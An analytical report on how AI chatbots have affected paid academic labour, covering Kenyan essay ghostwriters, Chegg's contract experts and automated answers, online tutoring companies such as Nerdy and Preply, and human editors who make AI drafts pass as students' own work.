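After graduating in 2015, Bundi started a business that charged $40 to $70 a paper. He rented a house near a university, filled it with desks and mattresses, and hired students who wrote between classes. The business paid him at least five times what a public health job would have. A twelve-year career starting in 2011 would have ended in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. He now works for a German government development organisation, helping young Kenyans find digital work. The Next Web does not report what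 happened to the students he hired.

Frida Mwangi had already lost a different kind of online work, transcribing recordings. She started in 2015, while raising four children, and the work began to decline in 2017. Employers told her to run the audio through AI and correct the result. She found this slower than transcribing from scratch, because the software got medical terms wrong. Her wages fell anyway, and eventually the job disappeared. She now campaigns for gig workers.

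Mwangi's experience suggests that chatbots may not have caused every loss in Kenyan online work. It also suggests that employers may switch to AI before it saves workers any time, if it lets employers pay less.

### Where the figure of 40,000 comes from

*Kenya’s “Fake Essay” Writers and the Light they Shine* (Kingori, 2021), in print by September of that year, gave "conservative estimates of over 40,000 known writers" in Nairobi. Patricia Kingori, a sociologist at Oxford, later appeared in *The Shadow Scholars*, Eloise King's documentary about these writers, and coverage of the film spread the number.

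The meaning of the 40,000 figure changed as it was repeated. Prime Business Africa's *New documentary exposes Kenya's millions ghostwriting industry helping students cheat abroad* (2025) said 40,000 people in Nairobi earned a living from the work, while Gizmodo applied the figure to all of Kenya. In KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, an interview with King and Kingori, the presenter reported Kingori's view that the number of writers might double at the end of a semester. If the number can double within weeks, it must include many people who write only occasionally.

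Kingori cites three works for the estimate of 40,000 essay writers in Nairobi. One is Citizen Digital's *University students in Europe, US paying Kenyans to do their academic work*, which describes writers' pay but gives no number of writers. Another is a 2016 article on dissertation services. The third, a 2019 conference paper on online work in Kenya by Elvis Melia and three co-authors, seems the most likely origin, but later work by some of the same researchers does not support the figure.

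*The 3 a.m. Phone Call* (Melia, Wahu and colleagues, 2023) reports an estimate that 36,452 Kenyans earned money from online work of any kind, with a 95% confidence interval of 25,000 to 53,700. The estimate combined an index of online labour platforms with a 2018 phone survey. In the survey, 40% of respondents were academic writers, which implies about 14,600 nationwide. When the researchers asked online workers to guess the share, the average answer was 66.5%, which would imply about 24,200.

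Somebody may have rounded up the count of all online workers and mistaken it for a count of essay writers, but this is a guess. The trade could also have grown after 2018, especially when universities moved online, but Kingori's figure cannot include that growth because all three of her sources predate the pandemic.

The Times's main witness may have helped produce the research. The 2019 paper lists "Bundi Teresios" as a co-author. Melia and colleagues thank the German development agency GIZ for its support, and they also thank a research associate named Teresios Bundi. If this is the same man, as seems likely, his account and the research are not fully independent.

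Other estimates range widely. *The White-Collar Hustle* (Walker, 2019), an Oxford thesis on Kenyan academic writers, says their exact number is unknown but cites an estimate of 20,000. A survey for the Kenya Private Sector Alliance put the number at 168,022, according to Mesh's *Kumbe unaeza earn up to 20,000 Ksh per month*. The survey counted 1.2 million online workers in total, more than 30 times the 2018 estimate. It used a much broader definition of online work, which The Star's *Online workers in Kenya earning Sh20,773 per month* (2021) says included sports betting.

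| Source | People counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Academic writers in Kenya | 20,000 |
| Melia and colleagues | All online workers in Kenya, 2018 | 36,452 |
| Melia and colleagues, using the 40% share | Academic writers in Kenya, 2018 | about 14,600 |
| Melia and colleagues, using the 66.5% share | Academic writers in Kenya, 2018 | about 24,200 |
| Kingori | Known writers in Nairobi | over 40,000 |
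| Mesh | Academic writers in Kenya | 168,022 |

Account counts cannot establish how many Kenyans write academic work online. In March 2019, Walker found 2,671 accounts for Kenyans specialising in academic writing on the freelance site Upwork and 2,790 on Freelancer.com. Several people may share one account, and ODI's *What Kenyan ghost-writers can teach us about prejudice* says the real number of online workers could be up to eight times higher. Multiplying Walker's two counts by eight gives almost 44,000, but this uses the highest multiplier, double-counts anyone registered on both sites, and leaves out writers who work only through essay mills.

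Kenya probably had between 10,000 and 35,000 academic writers in 2018. The claim that Nairobi had 40,000 could be true of a busy month during the pandemic, but it is too weak to use as a baseline for counting lost jobs.

### Whether orders recovered in 2023

Some Kenyan writers noticed orders falling within months of ChatGPT's release. A writer named Collins told Rest of World in 2023 that he was getting 30 to 40-something assignments, down from 50 to 70 at the same time a year earlier. His monthly earnings had fallen from $900–$1,200 to $500–$800. Using the midpoint of each range, both fell by nearly 40%, so he was losing work rather than accepting lower rates.

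Wade Brian, a finance student who wrote on the side, completed up to 60 assignments a month in 2022. In March 2023 he got barely ten and earned less than 10,000 shillings, or $74, compared with 40,000 in his best month. Comparing March with his best month exaggerates the decline, but March should have been busy, since The Star's *Corona effects choke academic writers in Kenya* (2020) gives the normal high season as February to May.

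Competition from new writers could explain part of these losses. Adrian Nyanga, another freelancer, told Rest of World that jobs were already getting harder to find because so many people had joined the trade. King told KQED that a Facebook group for writers had about 60,000 members when she began work on the film in 2020 and roughly three times as many three years later. If the number of active writers had grown at the same rate, about 44% a year, while total orders held steady, the average writer would have lost 31% of their orders each year.

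This estimate of the effect of new competition is probably far too high. People can stay in a Facebook group after they stop writing, and demand also grew during the pandemic. Collins had been writing for nine years, so he should have been better protected from newcomers than most.

There is also direct evidence of clients using AI for work they had paid writers to do. In The Standard's *Kenya's academic writing industry threatened as students opt for AI*, Lawrence Osoro, who runs several writing accounts, said a long-standing client had used ChatGPT for an essay he would otherwise have ordered. Mary, a writer in Nakuru, said she had charged 500 to 700 shillings to research, write and edit an assignment, but some clients now sent her AI-written text to edit for about 300.

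Some of the lost business seems to have returned later in 2023. *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in Prothom Alo, quotes a writer named Langat, who said his income had dropped significantly at the start of the year, when "everyone had rushed to use the AI tools". He thought the market had since risen because some lecturers could recognise AI-written work. Harold, a student in Wisconsin, went back to African writers after his university returned an assignment he had done with ChatGPT.

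Harold's experience shows how detection could have revived demand, but one writer and one customer are too few to show that the whole market recovered. Langat's orders could also have risen because a new term had started. UNSW's proven contract cheating cases fell by only 11% in 2023, which is consistent with a partial recovery, but proven cases lag behind purchases.

The evidence of a later fall is stronger. People Daily's *Kenya's academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs*, probably from 2025, quotes Benjamin Ngugi, who had written for more than six years. He said jobs had been very hard to get since the previous year, except for writers with long-established clients. Another writer, Miriam, said she refreshed her email all day, hoping for an order. UNSW's largest drop in cases also came in 2024.

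Orders probably fell in early 2023, recovered for some writers later that year, and fell again from 2024. The two declines are better documented than the recovery. No published data track the same writers through all three periods, so the recovery may have been limited to writers whose customers had been caught using AI.

### How subcontracting hides the losses

Most Kenyan essay writers do not appear on the platforms that sell their work. Melia and colleagues describe groups that operate like small firms, in which account managers pass orders to writers without employment contracts. Online writers in their 2023 survey estimated, on average, that 68% of their colleagues worked under someone else and had no account of their own.

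Some accounts let a manager take five or ten assignments at once, and the researchers saw one for sale that allowed 65. If such an account is no longer used, dozens of people may lose work, though the platform would count only one fewer active user. A survey sent through the platform would reach only the manager.

An account can also stay busy while the writers behind it lose all their work from it. Osoro charged 1,000 shillings for a 500-word essay and paid another writer 400 to produce it. Suppose a manager with these prices sells 100 essays a month, then loses 40% of the orders and drafts the rest with a chatbot. The manager still makes 60,000 shillings a month, before any chatbot fees, but the writers' pay falls from 40,000 shillings to zero.

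| Monthly quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays sold | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Manager's income | 60,000 shillings | 60,000 shillings | none |
| Subcontracted writers' income | 40,000 shillings | 0 | −100% |
| Active accounts | 1 | 1 | none |

The manager now spends time editing drafts but earns as much as before, and could truthfully tell a reporter that business was fine. Something similar happened in practice with Collins, who told Rest of World that he used ChatGPT to generate material he had previously outsourced to other freelancers. His own orders fell by about 40%, but the writers he used to hire may have lost all the work he gave them.

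Managers can also cut pay by requiring more words per page without lowering the advertised page rate. During a slump in April 2020, a manager told a group of Nairobi writers that they would earn 300 shillings a page and that each page would have 300 words instead of 275, according to The Star. If the page rate stayed the same, the change would reduce pay per word by about 8%. That slump came before ChatGPT, so a pay cut alone does not show that AI was responsible.

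Official statistics show almost none of these losses. ITIF (2021) notes that labour surveys and tax data miss much online freelance work because earnings are small and often supplement other income. Many Kenyan writers also have reason to conceal the work. Melia and colleagues found that these writers tended to buy existing accounts on the black market and work under false identities.

The loss would not appear in unemployment figures either. Under the standard international definition, someone who does even an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed, so Brian could go from 60 assignments a month to ten without being counted as unemployed. Many others were full-time students with no formal job to lose. Academic writers in the 2018 survey had a median age of 23, and most had started in their third or fourth year of university.

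The group is also too small to show up in national data. Even 40,000 people would be fewer than one in a thousand of Kenya's 54 million inhabitants, and the available youth unemployment rates differ by far more than that. Prothom Alo gives 13.35% for people aged 15 to 24, while The Next Web gives a rate above 25%.

Women may bear a disproportionate share of the hidden losses. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated that women made up 40% of writers without their own accounts but only 25% of those who gave work to others. If managers replace subcontracted writers with AI, women's share of the lost work would be larger than their share of account owners.

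### Chegg's experts in India

Chegg's experts dealt with its Indian subsidiary without going through an account manager. But Chegg paid them by the answer, so if the number of questions fell by half in a month, their income fell by roughly half too, even without layoffs.

Kruppa (2024) wrote in *How ChatGPT brought down an online education giant* that Chegg had built up its answers with thousands of contractors in India. Figures of 70,000 and 150,000 experts have also circulated for the company's network, but the number of questions on the site suggests that they could not all have made a living there.

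Students posted about 20,000 questions a day on Chegg from April to August 2020 in the five subjects that Lancaster and Cotarlan studied. If experts answered 90% of them, as they had on one day in 2019, they produced roughly 540,000 answers a month. An expert needed to write about 160 answers a month to earn the minimum in Chegg's advertised pay range, so these subjects could have supported about 3,400 people at that pay.

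If 70,000 experts had shared the same work, each would have written fewer than eight answers a month and earned about $19 at $2.50 an answer. If 150,000 had shared it, each would have written fewer than four. Chegg covered other subjects too, but those would have needed many times the traffic of these five to give everyone a regular income. The larger totals make sense as counts of people registered to answer questions, most of whom must have done so rarely, but not as estimates of how many jobs AI could have destroyed.

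Demand for the experts' work almost certainly fell. An investment bank's survey, cited by Kruppa, found that 30% of college students intended to use Chegg in autumn 2024, down from 38% that spring. The share planning to use ChatGPT rose from 43% to 62%. Chegg's academic revenue fell 43% in 2025.

The experts' income may not have fallen at the same rate as Chegg's revenue, because some subscribers only read old answers. Students with new questions had the most to gain from a chatbot that could answer immediately. If they left first, or stayed but posted fewer questions, experts would have lost work before Chegg lost a similar share of its revenue.

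Chegg should be able to measure precisely how much income its contributors lost, since paying by the answer requires a record of who answered what. The same records would show whether many occasional contributors each lost a few dollars or a smaller group lost their main income. No one could measure this for the Kenyan trade, where a manager may pay writers privately and the essay mill may not know that they exist.

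### Those who left and those who still write

Some writers who left the trade stayed in online work. Even before ChatGPT, academic writers often moved into writing articles for websites, according to Melia and colleagues. People Daily found former essay writers trying search-engine content and virtual assistance, while others edited AI drafts. One of them, Kevin, said that even editing work was inconsistent because everyone was trying to do it.

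These alternatives are also exposed to AI. In an index run by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, leading models completed 2.5% of a set of online freelance tasks in October 2025 and 16% by July 2026. Kenya's government had been training graduates for freelance platforms since 2016, and in 2022 it adopted a ten-year plan that relied further on outsourced digital work. Someone who lost essay orders and moved to other online freelance work might soon have faced competition from AI again.

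Moving into formal employment is also difficult because, as Kingori points out, writers cannot disclose their experience when applying for legitimate jobs. A graduate with years of research and writing experience can therefore appear to have no work history. Bundi, who gave up a career in public health while essays paid better, told the Times that classmates who stayed in the field had risen through the ranks and that he would have to start at entry level if he returned.

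Some people stopped writing for reasons other than AI. Walker found that Kenyans mainly did academic writing part-time while studying, as a stopgap after graduation or to supplement a salary. Many would have left within a few years anyway. AI may have kept younger students from finding the work that older ones had relied on, and articles about people who lost their livelihoods probably leave out those who never got a first order.

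The former workers journalists can find may also be unrepresentative. Bundi and Mwangi both moved into public roles connected with digital work, which makes them easier to reach and more comfortable speaking under their own names. Someone who returned to a family farm or took a job in a shop is harder to trace. Interviews with people like Bundi and Mwangi could therefore exaggerate how well former writers recovered, even if their accounts of the collapse are accurate.

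Interviews with people who still write have the opposite problem, because they leave out those who quit. Gizmodo reports that Alphline, who started in 2021, told the Times that business was as good as ever because AI let her draft faster and take on more work. That could be true even if the trade had collapsed. If it had shrunk from 20,000 writers to 2,000, and those who remained earned as much as before, 90% of the work would have gone, yet every remaining writer could say the same. Some might even be busier, having picked up customers from writers who had left.

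Average earnings are unreliable for the same reason. In the 2018 survey, active online workers reported earning an average of 37,000 shillings a month from online work. In February 2023, men working as online writers also reported about 37,000, and the few women in the sample about 41,000. The two surveys covered different groups, and inflation had reduced the value of the shilling in between. Even with identical samples, a stable average among people still earning would leave out those who had stopped.

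*The Shadow Scholars* comes closer to following people over time, because King and Kingori stayed in touch with their subjects for more than four years. One of them, Chege, had earned enough by working for a single student over several years to buy a car and pay for his sister's university education. King told KQED that AI had definitely reduced writers' incomes, but that after the first panic many argued that their expertise still gave them an advantage. But the filmmakers chose their subjects for a documentary, and they did most of the filming before the decline that writers reported from 2024.

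A better sample already exists. In February 2023, Melia and colleagues tried to call back all 527 people from their 2018 survey, including those who had stopped working online, and added new respondents from writers' social media groups. They asked about ChatGPT but had not yet analysed how its use was changing the work. Calling the same people again would reach both former and current writers and show how many had stopped writing, when, and what they did instead.

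## Which kinds of paid tutoring AI replaced

People pay tutors for different things. Some students want a quick answer to one question before a deadline, and others want an explanation of why the answer is right. Language learners often pay for practice with someone who corrects them. Many parents pay mainly for a person who turns up every week and keeps their child working. An ordinary lesson can include all of these, but a chatbot can replace some much more easily than others.

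AI has clearly taken business from paid services that provide quick answers. The evidence is mixed on whether it has also replaced paid explanations, and there is little sign so far that it has replaced weekly sessions with a tutor.

### Quick answers

Chegg closed its live tutoring service on 31 January 2021 and replaced it with a chatbot. The service had run since 2014 and paid tutors by the minute, which suited students with a single question. Chegg itself made this substitution, but it did so 22 months before ChatGPT's release, so the closure can't count towards ChatGPT's effect. Chegg said live tutoring had never been a big part of its business, so few tutors may have lost much work.

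Chegg's homework subscriptions are better evidence, because they offered quick written answers and their revenue collapsed after 2023. A live tutor who sells single answers also competes with free AI, and usually charges more than Chegg.

Some observers expected this early on. Mollenkamp (2023), in *Will ChatGPT Make Students Turn Away From Homework-Help Services?*, quoted the education technology columnist Phil Hill, who thought online tutoring companies such as Tutor.com might lose business too. Derek Newton, who writes a newsletter on academic dishonesty, argued that students who wanted answers would accept slightly worse ones if they were free. A Chegg spokesperson told Mollenkamp, "We do not expect ChatGPT to materially impact our business". Nine weeks later, Chegg warned investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth.

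Hill's forecast for Tutor.com is hard to check because the company is privately owned. So are Wyzant, a tutoring marketplace, and Paper, which sells online tutoring to school districts. Most of the public evidence on live tutoring therefore comes from one listed company, Nerdy.

### Explanations on an SAT forum

*Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) examines a Reddit forum for students preparing for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It separates requests to explain a particular question from requests for strategy, such as how to plan revision or raise a score. The study covers August 2021 to July 2024, 16 months before ChatGPT's release and 20 months after.

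A keyword search found 42,673 posts asking for help. Simple rules sorted the clear ones, and a classifier trained on 200 hand-labelled posts sorted most of the rest. About 8,300 posts were too unclear to use. Koonchanok fitted a trend to the monthly counts before ChatGPT's release, adjusted for the time of year, and tested for a jump at the release and a change in the trend afterwards. The study has no comparison group because every user gained access to ChatGPT at once.

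The table converts the estimates into percentages. The last column adds the change in trend to the earlier trend.

| Type of request | Posts | Monthly trend before | Jump at release | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 20,897 | −0.9% | −3% | +3.6% |
| Explanation, all subjects | 13,476 | −1.7% | −7% | −0.5% |
| Explanation, maths | 6,308 | −1.6% | −14% | +0.1% |
| Explanation, reading | 1,141 | −2.1% | +5% | −0.6% |
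| Explanation, writing | 1,628 | −1.6% | +24% | −4.2% |

Requests for explanations were already falling by about 18% a year before ChatGPT was released. The further 7% drop at the release is not statistically significant (p = 0.294), but that p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −19% to +7%, so a moderate loss is still possible.

Maths was the only subject with a statistically significant immediate drop in requests, of 14% (p = 0.026), although the abstract reports no immediate decline in any subject. Maths requests then stopped falling, and after about nine months they were back at the level expected from the earlier trend. Students may have tried ChatGPT, found too many mistakes and returned to the forum. Koonchanok cites an early evaluation in which ChatGPT solved about 70% of SAT-style maths problems. Today's models are far more accurate, so the 2023 recovery is a poor guide to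 what students do now.

Requests for writing help, by contrast, fell faster after the release (p = 0.032). But the study ran six tests for changes after the release across the three subjects, and neither the maths nor the writing results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

The rise in strategy requests has much stronger statistical support (p < 0.001). Koonchanok suggests that AI supports planning while leaving room for human discussion. A change in the exam may be a simpler explanation. The SAT moved from paper to computer outside the United States in March 2023 and inside it a year later, which gave students a reason to ask how to prepare. The new version also merged reading and writing into one section, so fewer students may have called a question a "writing" question.

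Koonchanok concludes that generative AI did not displace peer support for the SAT. Even if that is right, some students could still have stopped paying for explanations, because switching from a tutor to ChatGPT saves them money, unlike switching from a free forum. Students can also ask both ChatGPT and the forum at no extra cost.

### Practice with feedback

AI is most likely to have replaced paid practice in language learning, because learners need many hours of conversation and chatbots can now supply it. The language app Duolingo includes AI conversation practice in its paid subscriptions. Its paying subscribers rose 17% to 12.7 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Everything-PR's *EdTech Marketing in 2026* (2026).

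That growth may not have come at the expense of human tutors. Duolingo's revenue had doubled in 2020, before it offered any such practice, and many subscribers would probably never have paid for private lessons.

Preply, the main marketplace for human language tutors, also appears to be growing. It had more than 100,000 tutors in January 2026, when it raised $150 million at a $1.2 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Preply raises $150M to enhance human-led language learning with AI* (2026). The investment research firm Sacra estimates that about 95% of Preply's revenue comes from languages, so its growth is weak evidence about maths or science tutoring.

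Tutor numbers are also a weak measure of bookings. wallstreet-online's *Preply Raises $150M to Transform Education with Human & AI Learning* reports that Preply's bookable tutors have tripled in number. If lessons had doubled, the average tutor would teach a third fewer of them. Preply keeps 18% to 33% of what students pay, so its revenue would be a better measure, but Sacra's estimate of $50 million is for 2021.

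Preply's valuation shows that an investor expected people to keep paying for human lessons. Allen Mask of WestCap, an investment firm that had just invested in Preply, said in the company's announcement that learners thrive when technology supports human instruction. However, investors had once valued Course Hero at three times as much as Preply.

### A tutor every week

Nerdy, the American owner of Varsity Tutors, sells families monthly memberships for regular online sessions with a tutor. Its financial results are the closest thing to a public record of demand for human tutors who keep learners working.

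| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Members at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $45.3m | −11% | about 30,600 |
| July–September 2025 | about $37m | about −1% | 34,300 |
| October–December 2025 | $49.1m | +2% | 33,200 |
| January–March 2026 | $48.7m | +2% | 36,900 |
| April–June 2026 | $43.3m | −4% | 29,100 |
| July–September 2026 | $33.2m | about −10% | — |

Nerdy's membership drops every summer, but it was also 5% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier (Nerdy, 2026). At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to halve. In the same quarter, Chegg's academic revenue was falling fast enough to halve in about nine months.

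Revenue alone would make Nerdy look healthier than it was. In March 2026, the company's annualised membership revenue was 2% higher than a year before, even though it had 9% fewer members, because the average member paid 12% more, at $374 a month (Nerdy, 2026).

Nerdy may have lost some members to AI, but its own decisions could also explain the loss. It raised prices in February 2025, which probably drove some families away. It also moved towards memberships that it describes as built around a weekly tutoring habit, which suit occasional users less well. In late 2025, Nerdy blamed lower membership mainly on operational problems. Companies have reason to prefer explanations they can fix, so this is not strong evidence that AI wasn't responsible, but the rate of decline fell for four consecutive quarters while chatbots were improving quickly.

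If AI mainly replaced occasional help, the members who left would mostly be those who booked few sessions. That would explain why the remaining members pay more on average. A deliberate move to weekly lessons would also explain it, and telling the two apart would require data on how often former members had booked.

The number of working tutors fell more sharply than membership did. Nerdy had 9,100 active tutors in the last quarter of 2025, down 15% from 10,700, according to Quartr's *Nerdy (NRDY) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Revenue rose by 2% over the same period. Nerdy attributed a further fall in tutor numbers in early 2026 to incentives that gave its best tutors more learners. Tutors could therefore lose all their students to other tutors rather than to AI.

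Total pay for tutors also seems to have fallen. Nerdy's direct cost of providing its services dropped from about $17.4 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $15.3 million a year later. Nerdy (2026) attributed its improved margin to lower tutor costs and smaller accounting charges for software, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Nerdy told shareholders, "AI is how we operate. It is not what we sell." The company says it sells the relationship between a learner and a tutor. Susanna Loeb, an education researcher outside the company, offers support for the value of that relationship. Quoted in the Annenberg Institute's *As schools return to in-person learning, demand for online tutoring remains high*, she said that the tutoring with evidence behind it is intensive, with a consistent tutor who comes to know the student. She was comparing it with looser forms of online tutoring, not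 with AI.

### School contracts

In August 2026, Nerdy closed Varsity Tutors for Schools, which sold tutoring to American school districts. The end of pandemic funding is a better explanation for the closure than competition from ChatGPT.

Nerdy had launched the service during the pandemic, when districts were spending billions in federal aid to help students catch up. That aid ended in September 2024, and another large provider, FEV Tutor, closed abruptly in early 2025. The 74's *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite Lack of Evidence* reports that funding was only part of the problem. States such as Louisiana and Massachusetts still pay for tutoring, but districts increasingly wanted proof that it improved results, and experts said Varsity Tutors for Schools could not provide that proof.

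Some districts may have replaced contracted tutoring with AI tutors. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, grew from about 68,000 users in the 2023–24 school year to more than 700,000 in 2024–25, according to Everything-PR. The timing is consistent with this, but user numbers do not show that any district cancelled a tutoring contract to pay for Khanmigo, and districts that had lost federal aid would have had to cut spending anyway.

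School contracts also distort Nerdy's total revenue. Nerdy attributed its 11% fall in the second quarter of 2025 mainly to lower school revenue and to a $3 million state-funded programme that did not recur. *Nerdy (NYSE:NRDY) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.68 EPS* (Edgeman, 2026) reports revenue of $33.19 million for the third quarter of 2026, about $3.8 million less than a year earlier, when schools had brought in $3.7 million. If school revenue had disappeared completely, family revenue would have barely changed, but some school revenue probably came in before the August closure, so family revenue more likely fell slightly. Chegg's total revenue fell by 40% in the same quarter.

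### Why equal learning gains do not predict lost bookings

An early experiment suggested that ChatGPT could match human tutors at one part of their job, writing maths hints. The 274 participants learned about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from the tutors' (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024, cited in Koonchanok).

The result is less precise than "equal" implies. Even if Pardos and Bhandari had split all 274 people into only two groups, a simple comparison of scores would have had a margin of error of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation either way. The study also tested written hints, which are only one part of what a live tutor provides.

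A larger problem is that an experiment measures what people learn from the help they are given, while a family also has to consider whether the student will use it. Suppose an hour with a tutor and an hour with a chatbot each raise a student's test score by one point. The student would work with a weekly tutor for 30 hours over seven months and gain 30 points, but would give up working alone with a chatbot after eight hours and gain eight. An experiment comparing one hour of each would find no difference, even though the student would gain 22 more points with the tutor.

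At Nerdy's average of $366 a month, those points cost about $116 each. A more disciplined student might study for 25 hours without a tutor, so a tutor would add only five points, at more than $500 each. That student's family has a much better reason to cancel, although AI teaches both students equally well. Tutoring bookings therefore depend partly on how many students would keep working without a tutor, which a trial of hints does not measure.

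Tutors can also lose bookings to AI that teaches worse than they do. A student who only wants to finish an assignment may choose a chatbot that teaches nothing, as long as the answer is good enough to hand in. Tutors who mostly helped such students could lose their customers even if students learned more from human tutors in every trial.

Learning gains probably matter more for school contracts. A district pays for tutoring to raise results across many students, and it can require them to attend sessions during the school day. If AI produced the same gains at a lower price under those conditions, a district would have a strong reason to switch.

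## When sellers and writers use AI themselves

A school district that replaces its tutors with AI stops buying human help. A seller can also keep its customers and use AI to do the writing, so its writers lose work but its sales do not fall.

In the first quarter of 2024, Chegg's revenue was only 7% lower than a year earlier. Yet in January 2024 its software produced three times as many answers as there were new questions in January 2023. Chegg's experts could have lost most of their work that quarter without reducing revenue any further.

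### How Chegg automated its answers

In August 2023, while designing its AI service, Chegg abandoned content and software that no longer fitted its plans, at a cost of $41.8 million. Chegg (2023) told investors that, the next month, it showed a first group of users an interface that drew on its archive, its experts and generative AI.

Nathan Schultz, then Chegg's chief operating officer, did not expect human-written answers to remain an advantage for long. *Chegg got its “ass kicked” by AI* (Fore and Suarez, 2023) quotes him as predicting that content would be "100% commoditized" within two to three years. He thought Chegg would still have an edge in models trained for particular subjects.

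Chegg built those models from its experts' past work. It had about 90 million questions and answers that people had written and checked, which Schultz described as one of the best kinds of training data. The experts had given up their rights to each answer when Chegg paid for it, so they received only their usual piecework pay for answers that helped train their replacement.

Chegg launched automated answers in late December 2023. In January it produced more than 2.2 million solutions this way, each costing over 75% less than before (Chegg, 2024). The company finished the rollout by the summer.

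If the 2.2 million AI solutions were three times the number of new questions a year earlier, students asked only about 730,000 questions in January 2023. At that level of demand, AI could have displaced at most about 730,000 human answers, a third of the number it produced. The other solutions answered questions that students would probably not have posted under the old system.

The increase continued after January. Chegg (2024) reported that students asked over 9 million questions in the first quarter, up from 3.9 million a year earlier, while subscriber numbers fell by 8%. Questions rose by 74% in the second quarter and, according to Chegg (2024), by 79% in the third.

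Speed explains this growth better than price does, because subscribers could already post questions at no extra charge, up to a monthly limit. Students might have saved the service for their hardest problems when they had to wait for an expert, but they could ask about every step once answers came almost immediately.

Some of the growth may come from a change in what Chegg counted. It compared "questions" in 2024 with "new questions" in 2023, and the redesigned service may have counted as questions what the old one counted as archive searches. By spring 2024, 70% of subscribers were also using a conversational feature that prompted them to ask more questions.

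### What remained for the experts

Chegg's spending allows a rough estimate of how many answers people still write, a number the company has not published. In the second quarter of 2024, it spent $13 million on content, 7% less than a year earlier, although students asked 74% more questions (Chegg (2024)). Its growth figures for the half-year imply about 3.9 million questions in spring 2023 and 6.7 million in spring 2024. Content spending per question therefore fell 47%, from about $3.60 to $1.90.

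The earlier figure is plausible for human work, since paying an expert about $2.50 an answer would leave roughly a dollar for review and other costs.

Chegg said it was now producing solutions for 75% less than "human creation alone" would cost. If every answer had been that cheap, its spending on answers would have fallen by more than half, even with the extra questions. Spending fell by only 7%, which is consistent with 38% of answers still costing the full human price and the rest costing 75% less. In that case, people would have written about a third fewer answers than a year before.

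Experts probably lost more work than this. Content spending can cover more than answers to students' questions, such as the localised service Chegg was preparing for Mexico, and any such spending would leave less for experts. The rollout also finished only that quarter, so some answers came from a system Chegg was about to replace.

Experts could have regained some of this income by checking automated answers. Chegg said its 150,000 experts were helping to "optimize" its solutions, but it also described algorithms and a scoring rubric that assessed quality automatically. It did not say how many of the automated answers a person read. Even if people read them all, a 75% saving on $3.60 would leave only 90 cents per answer for both computing and checking, compared with the $2.50 an expert used to get for a full answer.

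By 2026 Chegg probably had little money left for new human answers. Chegg (2026) planned to cut capital spending, which had included content costs, by a further 60% and to put about 90% of the remainder into its skills business. That would leave Academic Services with an amount equal to about 4% of the company's total capital spending in 2025. Chegg credited AI for its lower capital spending, but by then it was also running the homework business for cash, and a company that expects a product to disappear has reason to stop adding to it even without AI.

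Automation did not save Chegg's business either. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, fell from 76% in the last quarter of 2023 to 57% two years later. EconoTimes reported that Chegg forecast a margin of 46% to 48% for the last quarter of 2026. Chegg could produce an answer for a quarter of what it used to cost, but its customers could also get cheap answers from chatbots, and Chegg's fixed costs were spread over much less revenue.

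### Essay writers who draft with AI

A few essay writers have told reporters how they use AI, though they have no company accounts to show how much of their work they have automated. Collins, a Kenyan freelancer, used ChatGPT for material that he had previously paid others to write. Alphline said that drafting with AI let her accept more orders.

Both were doing the same job as before but producing more. That preserves jobs only if orders grow as fast as output per writer. If AI let each writer finish twice as many essays and orders held steady, half of the writers could do all the work. The marketer Dmitry Leiko thought essay mills had stabilised at 60% to 70% of their former turnover. If orders fell by the same proportion, the trade would need only 30% to 35% of its writers if each doubled their output, or 48% to 56% if each produced 25% more.

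New customers are unlikely to make up the difference, because a writer who drafts with AI has to offer something a free chatbot does not, such as subject knowledge, a guarantee of a good mark or a lower risk of being caught.

### Editing AI text for students who fear detection

Some students now write a draft with a chatbot and pay a person to edit it so it passes as their own. People who do this work, and software sold for the same purpose, are often called humanizers. Mary, the writer in Nakuru, charged about 300 shillings (about $2.20) to edit such a draft, about half what she used to get for a whole assignment.

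She therefore needed two editing jobs to replace the income from one assignment. Her hourly pay would rise if an edit took less than half as long as an assignment, but her total income would recover only if she also found twice as many customers. Frida Mwangi's experience with automated transcripts showed that the time saved is uncertain.

Detection creates demand for this work because students who submit free AI text risk being caught. Suppose repeating a failed course would cost a student $500, and the student believes an editor would lower the chance of failing for AI misuse by two percentage points. The edit is worth $10 to that student, more than four times what Mary charged. The student only has to believe that the edit helps, so editors can find customers even if their work doesn't affect who is caught.

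Students who haven't used AI may also pay an editor, because they fear being falsely accused of using it. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor, a writer at the university, that teachers sometimes suspect AI in work that a student wrote alone. Editing for these students would be new work, since AI had not replaced an order from them. But when a former customer sends an AI draft to edit instead of ordering an essay, the editor recovers only part of the lost income.

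Nobody has counted human editors or their jobs, so it is unclear which kind of customer is more common. Editors such as Kevin, in Kenya, already struggled to find regular work. Joseph Thibault recorded growing traffic to AI writing sites, including sites whose software competes with them for customers.

The niche is probably short-lived. Chirikov expects detectors and humanizing software to keep improving in response to each other, which may sustain demand for editing but not for human editors. He also sees universities moving assessment into supervised settings, such as oral exams and handwritten tests in class, where an edited essay is no use, whether a person or software edited it.

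### How many students cheat with AI

Some students who hand in AI's work used to be customers of Chegg and the essay mills, but many others would never have paid a person. The largest study of the subject, by Chirikov and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Technology Sydney and Cornell, appeared in *Science* on 21 May 2026. It is based on a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 research-intensive public universities in the United States.

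The researchers used an indirect method, list randomization, because students have good reason not to admit to cheating. It randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group might see four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job" and "I have changed my major", while the other sees the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". Respondents report how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

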